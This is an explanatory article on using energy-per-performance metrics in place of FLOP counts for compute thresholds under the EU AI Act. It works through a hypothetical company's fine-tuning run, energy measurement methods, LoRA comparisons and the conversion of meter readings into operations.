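# Energy-per-Performance Metrics and the Compute Accounting of Fine-Tuning and Safety Updates

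## Fine-tuning, energy and compute thresholds

Energy per performance is the energy a training run uses divided by the improvement it produces on a stated test. Engineers use such measures to compare ways of adapting an AI model. The European Union's AI Act, like several other rules and proposals, instead attaches duties to a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Bigger runs generally take more electricity as well as more operations, and electricity is easier to meter. This raises the question of whether an energy measure could replace an operation count, particularly for the many small runs that adapt an existing model.

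A hypothetical company that sells software to accountants downloads an open model, whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to use, and trains it further on its own examples. Afterwards the company has two records. Its server's meter shows that the run used 12 kilowatt-hours, and the model's score on a bookkeeping test has risen from 61% to 68%. Someone then asks the company to report its training compute.

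### Pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that a computer combines with a piece of text to predict how the text continues. During training, the computer makes a prediction, measures how far it missed the real continuation, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and call the measured error the loss.

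Pre-training is the initial large run, in which a model typically learns from trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers; preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and the ratings help determine the next adjustment to the model.

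Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's parameters on additional data, and anyone who holds a copy of the parameters can do it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. It needs less memory than full fine-tuning and produces a small add-on file instead of a second copy of the whole model.

Developers have usually used much less compute for post-training than for pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. That has begun to change. In a study with the same main title for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated that post-training took roughly 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1,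 a Chinese reasoning model, and said they would probably not have expected this a year earlier.

### Operations, energy and power

Computers usually hold a model's parameters as floating-point numbers, a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation on these numbers, such as a multiplication. The European Commission's *Article 3* page of the AI Act gives a slightly wider legal definition, which includes "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

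Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with NVIDIA's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

Energy and power are related in the same way. Power is the rate at which a machine draws energy, measured in watts, or joules per second. Energy is the total, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is the energy used by drawing a thousand watts for an hour, or 3.6 million joules, so the company's 12 kilowatt-hours are 43.2 million joules. A server drawing 4.5 kilowatts for two hours and forty minutes would use that much energy, as would one drawing half as much power for twice as long. The meter reading doesn't distinguish the time the chips spent calculating from the time they spent waiting for data.

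### Why regulators count training operations

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that loss falls predictably as pre-training compute grows. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 231 language models and found that the larger runs reached lower loss, a comparison that Erben and colleagues reproduce. Lower loss tends to go with better results on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures will have greater consequences.

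Each step in that chain is a correlation, and none is tight. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them further. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accordingly call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it all the same as an initial filter, a cheap way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and they give six features that suit it to the job:

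- Training compute tracks risk, through the chain from loss to capability.
- It is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use.
- It is hard to circumvent, because a developer who cuts compute without improving the method gets a weaker model. Adjusting the score on a particular benchmark costs much less.
- Developers can estimate it before training begins and know it before release.
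- Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, could check it without seeing the model's design or data.
- It tracks cost, so the duties fall on organisations that can afford them. Heim and Koessler put 10^25 operations at about $7 million, on an optimistic rental price and without staff or experiments; the European Commission puts such a run in the tens of millions.

Recital 112 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, supports the point about timing. It gives the same reason, that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance.

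Outside checks on compute figures appear feasible but are still largely unused. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could probably work out how much compute a customer's job used from the billing records and basic technical data they already hold. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on self-reported figures, and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them. Some developers may not have an exact figure to report, because companies do not necessarily track the precise compute they use (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025). Energy is appealing partly because an outside party, the electricity supplier, already meters it, although the meter covers a whole building rather than a single training run.

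The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it classes models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A FLOP threshold is a compromise of the sort that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes, between the property that ought to attract scrutiny and one that can be measured.

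### Three links from the meter to the threshold

Such a law could use energy per performance in place of training compute only if energy can be converted into operations, operations into performance, and performance into a position relative to the threshold.

The number of operations the company performed with 12 kilowatt-hours depends on the chip, how busy it was and the kind of arithmetic. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simpler steps. On the figures they take from the BitNet paper, a multiplication and an addition together use 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the common 16-bit format and 0.20 picojoules in BitNet, a 38-fold difference. They then divide the standard operation count by 38 to get an adjusted count for BitNet, so each operation counts for less because it uses less energy. The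 Commission's guidance to developers instead counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

The number of operations is most closely linked to performance in pre-training, where the scaling laws were measured, and less closely afterwards. Erben and colleagues report that post-training compute correlates weakly with average results over many tasks and does not reliably predict the result on any single task. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematical word problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. The accounting company's seven-point gain could likewise have come from a few well-chosen examples or from many poor ones. Performance can also rise without any training when a model does more computation while answering, and *Beyond Training*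 (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes imposes a duty based on that computation.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A bookkeeping test cannot show whether a model meets that definition, because a score of 68% might be the best in the world or mediocre, and even the best bookkeeping model might be poor at everything else. The EU's threshold is a number of operations, so a regulator would have to convert the score back into FLOP or set a new threshold in units of performance.

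### What the company would need to know

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute by any method that is accurate enough. They describe two widely used approaches, neither of which uses electricity or test scores. The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the run achieved. The architecture-based formula, for the commonest type of large language model, is

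C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four when the computer works backwards to find the adjustments. Erben and colleagues count four in total for parameters that stay frozen, as most do under LoRA.

Suppose the company finds in its logs that it trained all the parameters on eight A100 chips for 9,600 seconds, at 40% utilisation. The hardware formula gives 8 × 9,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. If the model has 8 billion parameters and the training files held 200 million tokens, the other formula gives the same answer. Real figures rarely agree this closely. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues compared, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

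Utilisation is the figure a small company is least likely to have recorded. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, which would put this run anywhere from 4.8 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. A guess of 40% could be off by half in either direction, but the European Commission asks for estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. Counting parameters and tokens is the better method here, because the parameter count comes with the model and the company can get the token count from its own files.

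The company would also need to know the original model's training compute. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a downstream modifier (a party that changes another party's model) generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original compute. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training compute was about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 25,000 times the compute used in the company's run.

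To fit 2.4 × 10^23 operations into 43.2 million joules, each operation would have to use less than 0.0002 picojoules, several hundred times below the BitNet figure. The electricity reading can therefore rule out that the company came anywhere near the threshold, although it cannot supply the compute figure for the report.

### Choosing a method and setting a legal measure

The company itself can use energy per performance to compare fine-tuning methods without counting operations. The full fine-tuning run used 12 kilowatt-hours to gain seven points, or about 1.7 per point. Suppose a LoRA run on the same server used 5 kilowatt-hours and reached 66%, a gain of five points at 1 kilowatt-hour per point. Because the model, test and machine are the same, the company can attribute most of the difference to the method. It can also see that full fine-tuning used an extra 7 kilowatt-hours to gain the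 last two points, and decide whether its customers would notice them.

A legal measure has to compare companies that use different models, hardware and tests, and that have a reason to pick whichever test makes them look best. It also has to reflect the size of a run, which a ratio of energy to performance does not. A run that used 5 kilowatt-hours for five points and one that used 30 kilowatt-hours for thirty points both score 1 kilowatt-hour per point. Heim and Koessler want a first filter to be available early, but this ratio cannot be calculated until someone has trained and tested the model.

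Energy per point is also difficult to interpret. An engineer wants it to be low, but a regulator concerned with capability might examine a low-energy run more closely because its developer got more performance from each joule. The AI Act does not adjust an individual model's compute count for such gains. Instead, Article 51 has the Commission amend the thresholds, when necessary, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, which changes the thresholds for every developer at once.

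## Measuring the energy cost of a performance gain

The accounting company's figure of 1.7 kilowatt-hours per point came from one energy reading and two test scores. It depended on choices about where to put the meter, when to start and stop it, and which test to use, and different choices could have changed the figure severalfold. The usual procedure is to decide which equipment to count, sample its power, add up the samples over the run, decide how to treat idle power, test the model before and after, and divide the energy by the points gained.

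### Chip, server or building

Many studies count only the energy used by graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training and have built-in power sensors that software can read. A broader measurement also includes the server's ordinary processors, memory, drives and fans, and a still broader one adds the data centre's network switches and cooling.

In *MLPerf Power*, Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) set out the rules of an industry benchmark for energy efficiency. For training, they measure the servers and the network between them rather than the chip alone, because other parts of the system are busy at different moments, such as processors while loading data and the network while the GPUs exchange results. They exclude storage servers and separate cooling equipment, which they had no method for measuring yet. The total therefore includes the fans inside an air-cooled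 server but leaves out most of the cooling for a liquid-cooled one, which happens at building level, so two machines could do identical work and have different energy results for that reason alone.

Operators often convert server energy to building energy using power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.5, the company's 12 kilowatt-hours at the server become 18 at the building. Tschand and colleagues reject PUE because an efficient building could mask an inefficient machine and because they could not practically verify the figures that companies supplied. That is sensible for a benchmark of machines, but anyone who wants to know how much electricity a run took from the grid still needs to include the building's share.

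Some of the energy may also be used on another company's servers. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on one GPU with a maximum draw of 600 watts. Each run took about 26 hours, so the GPU used at most about 15.6 kilowatt-hours per run. But a second language model, running on servers at an outside company, Groq, graded every answer against a list of criteria. The grading took up most of the elapsed time, and the local power log includes none of its electricity. A developer who moved more work to such a service would report less energy per point of improvement, even if total energy use did not fall.

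### From power readings to kilowatt-hours

With power readings P₁, P₂ and so on, taken Δt seconds apart, the usual approximation for the energy of a run is

E = Σ ½ (Pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁) × Δt

which treats power as changing in a straight line from one reading to the next. If a server draws 4,400 watts at one reading and 4,600 ten seconds later, that interval contributes 4,500 × 10 = 45,000 joules, or 0.0125 kilowatt-hours. *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs* (2026) applies this rule to GPU readings at each training step and reports the total beside the model's accuracy.

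Calculating energy use is easy, but the power readings can be inaccurate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compares NVIDIA's standard monitoring program with a physical power meter on nine workloads. Running a workload once and trusting the program gave errors of up to 70%. One cause is that the sensor may average power over only part of the interval between updates. In the case tested on an A100, it covered 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so three-quarters of the activity went unrecorded. A more careful procedure cut the average error from 39% to 5%. These gaps probably matter less in a steady run of several hours than in a short test program, but a longer run doesn't reduce error from the sensor's own components.

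CodeCarbon, a program common in fine-tuning studies, takes the GPU reading and adds estimates for the processor and memory. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026), citing work by Fischer, reports that CodeCarbon underestimates energy use by 20% to 30%, partly because it leaves out cooling. If the company's 12 kilowatt-hours had come from CodeCarbon, the true figure would be between 15 and 17. In *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2023) found that a physical meter attached to their own machine read only 5.9% higher than CodeCarbon on average, though the meter did not cover the building's cooling either. A constant shortfall does not affect an engineer's comparison of two methods on one machine, but it matters when two companies with different tools report absolute figures.

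Some studies estimate energy use by multiplying the running time by the chip's rated power instead of measuring power with a sensor. Tschand and colleagues warn that such ratings describe what the cooling and power supply must be able to handle, and often grossly overstate what a typical job draws.

Energy measurements also need a rule for when to start and stop. Tschand and colleagues count only the training iterations and leave out data preparation, whereas other studies measure from the launch of the program and include loading the model. The difference is negligible in a run of several weeks, but it can matter in a short one. One of the fine-tuning runs that Wang and colleagues measured lasted 59 seconds, and loading a model can take a large part of a minute.

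### Idle time and waiting time

A server draws power even when idle. Suppose the company's machine idles at 0.9 kilowatts, which comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours over two hours and forty minutes. Subtracting that leaves 9.6 kilowatt-hours, or 1.4 per point instead of 1.7. The lower figure is right if the company would have left the server on anyway and wants to know how much energy the run added. If it rented the server for this job, the idle energy should be counted too. A study that gives both figures lets readers choose. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) draws on measurements that make this possible, which researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory took from a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, both in training and at idle.

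The energy GPUs use while waiting during a run belongs in the run's total, because the run causes the waiting. In reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs often generates answers, known as rollouts, while a second group waits to train on them. The first group then waits while the second trains. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, count every GPU the job occupies, busy or waiting, but not CPUs, networking or cooling. On 40 H100s, they lowered the chips' clock speed from a peak of 1,980 megahertz to 1,500 for generation and 1,200 for training. GPU energy per token fell by 28%, and the work slowed by less than 0.4%. The model in this arrangement learns from the same answers in the same order, so its score should not change and the energy per point should also fall by 28%. Subtracting idle power would have hidden part of this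 saving.

Rollouts can account for most of the total energy. Sharma and colleagues cite Morrison and colleagues (2026), who reported that post-training the open model Olmo 3 32B to reason used 17 times as much data-centre energy as post-training the instruction-following version, largely because of the rollouts.

### Joules per token, energy per point and the cost of the last point

Once the energy E is known, it can be divided by several quantities. Joules per token is E divided by the number of tokens processed, which equals average power divided by tokens per second. An engineer can calculate it without testing the model, and use it to compare chips and settings or to forecast the electricity needed for a dataset of known size.

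*Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (Avinash, 2025) reports speeds and energy estimates for fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card. (QLoRA is a form of LoRA that stores the frozen parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory.) The fastest of three configurations processed 628 tokens a second and the slowest 360. The card did not report its power draw, so Avinash assumed a typical draw of 95 watts and a maximum of 115, which gave estimates of 0.15 to 0.32 joules per token. Because the assumed power was the same for every configuration, the ranking by energy is the same as the ranking by speed. Avinash also switched off evaluation during the runs, so they don't show which configuration produced the best model.

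The word "token" needs a definition too. Wang and colleagues include the padding that fills short examples up to a common length, while Sharma and colleagues count only the tokens in the model's answers that contribute to the loss. Figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable, regardless of the hardware used.

Total energy per point brings in performance. If the model scores S₀ before the run and S₁ after it, the formula is

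average energy per point = E / (S₁ − S₀)

Marginal energy per point compares two runs, or two stages of one run, a and b:

marginal energy per point = (E_b − E_a) / (S_b − S_a)

Suppose a model gains 5 points from 10 kilowatt-hours of training and 6 points from 20. The average energy per point rises from 2 to 3.3 kilowatt-hours. The marginal energy per point is much higher, because the second 10 kilowatt-hours added only one point, five times the average for the first five. The average is useful for comparing finished runs that reached about the same score, but the decision to continue training should be based on the marginal figure.

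A third formula, easily confused with these, appears in *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues, 2026). It divides the model's final accuracy by the energy of the run, so it also counts what the model could do before the run. The accounting company's model would score 68 / 12, or 5.7 points per kilowatt-hour. If the company had stopped after 0.01 kilowatt-hours, with accuracy still at 61%, the model would have scored 6,100. Such a ratio works better for answering questions than for training, because a model uses energy afresh on every query. Hazy Research's *Metrics Reference*, the documentation of a measuring tool, defines accuracy per joule this way, as accuracy divided by average energy per query.

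Tschand and colleagues largely avoid ratios for training. Every entrant in the benchmark must reach the same quality target, and the organisers compare how much energy each used to reach it. Tschand and colleagues list "energy cost per accuracy improvement" among the measures that researchers still need to develop.

### What a fine-tuning run costs

Wang and colleagues, who did much of the early measurement, pre-trained BERT, a small, older type of language model, and then fine-tuned it on eight datasets on the same machine. Pre-training used 368 kilowatt-hours. Fine-tuning used 0.94 kilowatt-hours on the largest dataset, which had 433,000 examples, and 0.008 on the smallest, which had about 6,000. Pre-training used as much energy as roughly 400 fine-tuning runs on the largest dataset or 45,000 on the smallest.

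They also found that, on given hardware, elapsed time and the number of tokens, including padding, predicted a run's energy use well, while the number of examples did not. A thousand question-answering examples, with a median length of 159 tokens, took 7.6 times as much energy as a thousand sentiment-classification examples, with a median length of ten. The older of their two machines consistently used more energy for the same number of tokens. These results date from 2023 and come from models far smaller than those companies fine-tune now, so the range of 400 to 45,000 is best treated as historical. The dependence on tokens and time should apply more readily to current models because it follows from how training works.

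The energy a fine-tuning job uses depends on how many chips run it. Tschand and colleagues report results for LoRA fine-tuning of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three sizes of system. Between the smallest and the largest, the number of chips rose 64-fold, training time fell by 93% (a speed-up of about 14) and energy rose 3.8-fold. Total chip-hours therefore rose roughly 4.5-fold. With more chips, each spends more of its time exchanging data and less of it calculating, and the network draws power as well. The quality target was the same throughout, so a company that used the largest system to finish sooner would report almost four times as much energy per point of performance gain as one that used the smallest, for an equally good model.

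Ribeiro and colleagues measured energy and quality together in federated fine-tuning, where many participants train on their own data and a server averages the results. They simulated 50 participants on one GPU at a time and trained LoRA add-ons for two small models to spot anomalies in computer logs. Each participant took either 10 or 100 training steps per round. On two of the three GPU types, 100 steps used six to eight times as much energy as 10 and added very little accuracy, because the models were already close to the maximum. All the short runs used less than 1 kilowatt-hour, while the long ones used more than 6.9 kilowatt-hours on one GPU type and more than 5.6 on the other.

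The third GPU type, an A100, used less than 1.5 kilowatt-hours even for the long runs, so it would rank first on energy alone. But the models trained on it were less accurate in every configuration. Ribeiro and colleagues could not explain why, and they advise against ranking hardware until the models match in quality. They ran each configuration only once, on one dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

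*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), which covers models that write computer code, reports larger numbers. Training energy ranged from 12.4 kilowatt-hours for prompt-tuning a model of 1 billion parameters to 89.7 for applying LoRA to one of 16 billion. (Prompt-tuning trains a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input and leaves the model itself unchanged.) The paper cites this range as evidence that prompt-based methods are more sustainable. But the models also differ in size by a factor of 16, so the comparison cannot show how much of the sevenfold gap is due to the method. Dividing energy by training time gives about 2.9 kilowatts in both cases, which suggests that the LoRA run used more energy simply because it took longer.

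### What LoRA saves and what it keeps

LoRA trains few parameters but doesn't cut energy use proportionally, because the computer still has to run every example through the whole frozen model and carry the error back through it. As *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) explains layer by layer, the method mainly saves the work of calculating adjustments to the frozen parameters. LoRA saves memory more dependably than energy, although a job that fits on fewer chips may use less energy for the reason seen with Llama 2.

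The most extensive evidence on how LoRA and full fine-tuning compare in quality comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, who work at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, used four customers' datasets to fine-tune nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with both methods, each on 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the margins were small. LoRA kept a median 98% of the improvement while training between 3% and 13% as many parameters. At that median, LoRA would use less energy per unit of improvement if it reduced total energy use by more than 2%.

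The 98% refers to loss on held-out examples, but a customer cares about how well the model does the job. O'Neill and colleagues checked whether the two are related. Within one model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss tended to go with answers that were judged better (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.88 in absolute value), but this relationship did not carry over from one model family to another. The 98% is also a median, so individual cases can be worse.

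In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three models to solve puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They report GPU-hours instead of energy, counting each hour on the faster of their two chip types as two. The table gives their selected run for each model and method.

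| Model | Full fine-tuning: GPU-hours | Full fine-tuning: accuracy | LoRA: GPU-hours | LoRA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only (the usual chatbot design), 1.7 billion parameters | 70 | 53.9% | 89 | 54.4% |
| Mixture-of-experts (uses some of its parameters for each token), 14.3 billion | 62 | 32.6% | 53 | 32.9% |
| Encoder-decoder (reads the whole input before answering), about 2 billion | 28 | 21.1% | 18 | 10.8% |

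For the decoder-only model, LoRA took 27% more GPU time because one pass over the data took about 53 minutes with either method and the best LoRA run needed more passes. For the mixture-of-experts model, LoRA saved a modest amount of GPU time with no loss of accuracy, as is commonly expected of it. For the encoder-decoder model, LoRA cut GPU time by about a third but halved the accuracy, so each point of final accuracy took about a quarter more time. Each pass took 27 minutes with LoRA and 14 without it, and the total fell only because the selected LoRA run stopped after 10 passes instead of 30.

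Energy use equals GPU-hours multiplied by average power per GPU, which may differ between the two methods. Nishat and colleagues tested only one model of each design and did not repeat runs with different random seeds. Their results rule out a fixed saving from LoRA but do not show which designs will benefit.

### The test, the starting score and the stopping point

A training run has a single energy total, but the measured performance gain depends on the test. Nishat and colleagues trained a decoder-only model on puzzles with small grids, then tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds. It solved 68.5% of those with small grids and 24.3% of those with large ones. Whoever picks the test can therefore greatly change the energy per point of gain, even after the run is over.

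The starting score matters because early points usually take less energy to gain. A model that begins at 30% on the bookkeeping test might gain twenty points from the same data and energy that take the company's model from 61% to 68%, because it has more easy mistakes to correct. Its developer would report 0.6 kilowatt-hours per point, against 1.7 for the company, even though its model would still score only 50%. Points also differ in value. A rise from 61% to 68% removes 18% of the errors, whereas one from 91% to 98% removes 78%. MLCommons (2025), the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, describes a similar pattern in running models rather than training them. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% of the original model's once reduced energy efficiency by up to half, though less precise arithmetic has since narrowed the gap.

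Test noise also affects the result, especially the energy per additional point. On a test of 500 questions, one point is five questions, so a few lucky guesses could account for the entire sixth point in the invented example. That point took 10 kilowatt-hours. If the true gain was only half a point, the energy used was 20 kilowatt-hours per point.

The total energy then depends on how long training continues once each further point takes more energy to gain. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes over the data, the judged quality of the answers stopped improving and the models got worse at following general instructions. A third pass would increase the total energy used, and so the average energy per point, by about half without adding any points.

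When the score does not change, the formula divides by zero and the ratio is undefined. This happened when Nishat and colleagues tested their decoder-only model on the original puzzle collection at several points during training. The model scored 0.5% before training, 2% after one pass, 3% after three, 0.5% again after five and 0.25% after ten. The energy per point on this test is therefore undefined at five passes, although the GPUs had been running for hours.

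A falling score is a bigger problem than an unchanged one, because dividing energy by the change in score still gives a number that looks usable. A run that uses 10 kilowatt-hours and loses one point gets −10 kilowatt-hours per point, and a run that uses 20 and loses one point gets −20. Ranking runs from lowest to highest would therefore put the more wasteful one first. In such cases the developer should report the energy and both scores and omit the ratio. This may well apply to safety updates, since their developers do not intend them to raise capability scores.

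### Search runs and failed runs

Developers rarely get their final model on the first attempt. They try different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and different numbers of passes over the training data, then keep the best result. Suppose the accounting company made five attempts at 12 kilowatt-hours each, one of which failed to improve the model. The run it kept used 1.7 kilowatt-hours per point gained, but the whole project used 60 / 7, or 8.6.

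The larger number is the correct measure of the energy used for the improvement. It includes the failed run because the company used that electricity in trying to gain those seven points. Leaving out failed runs because their own ratio is undefined would make methods that fail often look more efficient than they are. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, 38 of 1,008 planned runs did not improve on the original model. All 38 used LoRA at the highest learning rate tested, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. That is reasonable for a study of how well LoRA works at sensible settings, but a total of the electricity used would have to include them.

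The smaller number is better for comparing two methods whose good settings are already known, if the searches for those settings were similar. Nishat and colleagues tried 624 configurations in their first sweep, but the GPU-hours in the table cover only the six selected runs. The results of a search can also help developers who did not run it. O'Neill and colleagues found that one LoRA learning rate was close to the best for every model size they tested, so the next developer can start from that value. It would make little sense to count a share of the thousand runs behind it in that developer's total.

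Some researchers publish only a project total. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reports emissions of about 99 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for the whole study. At the stated Dutch average of 143 grams per kilowatt-hour, that implies roughly 700 kilowatt-hours. Readers cannot tell from this total how much energy each run used. A developer who wants to report the energy used by both the final run and the runs leading up to it has to log each run separately from the start.

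## Converting energy into operations

To convert an energy meter reading into training compute, a developer needs to know how many operations the chips completed per joule. The European Commission has two methods for estimating training compute, and the hardware-based one includes most of the terms needed for this conversion.

### The two official methods

The hardware-based formula, C = N × L × H × U, multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average utilisation. Developers and cloud companies usually record the total chip time, N × L, in GPU-hours. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s per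 chip, assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring programs display is the share of time the chip was doing anything at all, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is mostly waiting for data. The formula requires the share of peak speed that the run achieved, which Erben and colleagues derive from the number of tokens processed per second. A developer who entered 98% when the true share was 40% would overstate the compute by a factor of almost 2.5. The average also has to cover the whole of L. If a run lasted 100 hours, including 20 hours of restarts, and reached 40% while it was training, U is 32%.

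The architecture-based formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, needs only the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D). It applies to large language models with the usual dense design, which use every parameter to process every token. D counts a token each time the model trains on it, so in another of the Commission's examples, a model that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion. For a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active for each token.

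The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This omission usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the detailed calculation if developers begin to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

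The Commission's margin of 30% of the reported figure applies to any method, including one based on electricity. A developer who reports 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP should believe that the true figure lies between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^22. The top of that range is 1.86 times the bottom, so a developer who knows the true figure only to within a factor of two cannot meet the standard, whichever figure they report. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

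### From a meter reading to FLOP

If W is the average power of each chip in watts, the energy of the run in joules is

E = N × L × W

Dividing the hardware-based formula by this one gives the number of operations per joule, H × U / W, and so

C = E × H × U / W

The number of chips and the duration cancel out, so someone who knows only the meter reading and the type of chip can estimate the number of operations by assuming values for utilisation and power.

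NVIDIA rates the server version of the H100 at up to 700 watts. At that power and 40% utilisation, the chip performs about 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule ((9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 / 700), or about 2.0 × 10^18 per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose a company modifies a language model whose original training took 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the European Commission generally considers such a model to be general-purpose. Under the one-third rule for downstream modifiers, the company would take on a provider's duties if the modification used more than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation, this much training would use about 16 megawatt-hours (MWh). At 20% utilisation and the same power, it would use about 32 MWh.

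Now suppose the company has a meter reading of 16 MWh and knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 40%. The compute could be anywhere from 1.65 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the company reports the midpoint, it could be wrong by a third in either direction, which is just outside the Commission's margin.

The twofold gap in energy is probably an overestimate, because a chip that does less arithmetic usually draws less power. If power fell to 500 watts at 20% utilisation, the run would use 23 MWh instead of 32. The company would need to measure the actual power draw, because the chip's rating is a maximum, not an average.

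To find the average power from a meter reading, the company has to divide the energy by the chip-hours. Once it knows the chip-hours, it can use the Commission's formula without the electricity figure. The conversion is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know the chip-hours, and that person has to guess the power. The meter reading gives them a second way to estimate chip-hours but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about utilisation.

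### Chips, number formats and the position of the meter

A conversion rate from one type of machine can give the wrong operation count for another. In the accounting company's run, eight A100s performed about 9.6 × 10^18 operations on 12 kilowatt-hours, or 2.2 × 10^11 per joule. Applying the H100 rate to the same 12 kilowatt-hours would give 2.4 × 10^19 operations, two and a half times the true number.

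Most of that error comes from the chip. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s and is rated at 400 watts, so at equal utilisation each operation takes 1.8 times as much energy as on an H100. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the rest of the server. Eight A100s are rated at 3.2 kilowatts in total, while the company's meter recorded 4.5 kilowatts.

Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, also changes the rate. Erben and colleagues note that chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At the same power and utilisation, a developer who switched to 8-bit training would use half the energy for the same number of operations. The reported compute would not change, because the European Commission counts every operation equally. But a regulator who converted the electricity used into operations at the 16-bit rate would count only half of them.

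Many runs mix number formats, and a chip may do 16-bit training and 8-bit text generation at the same time. Monitoring tools cannot separate the two jobs' utilisation. Erben and colleagues suggest using the chip's peak speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to cause a large run to be mistaken for a small one.

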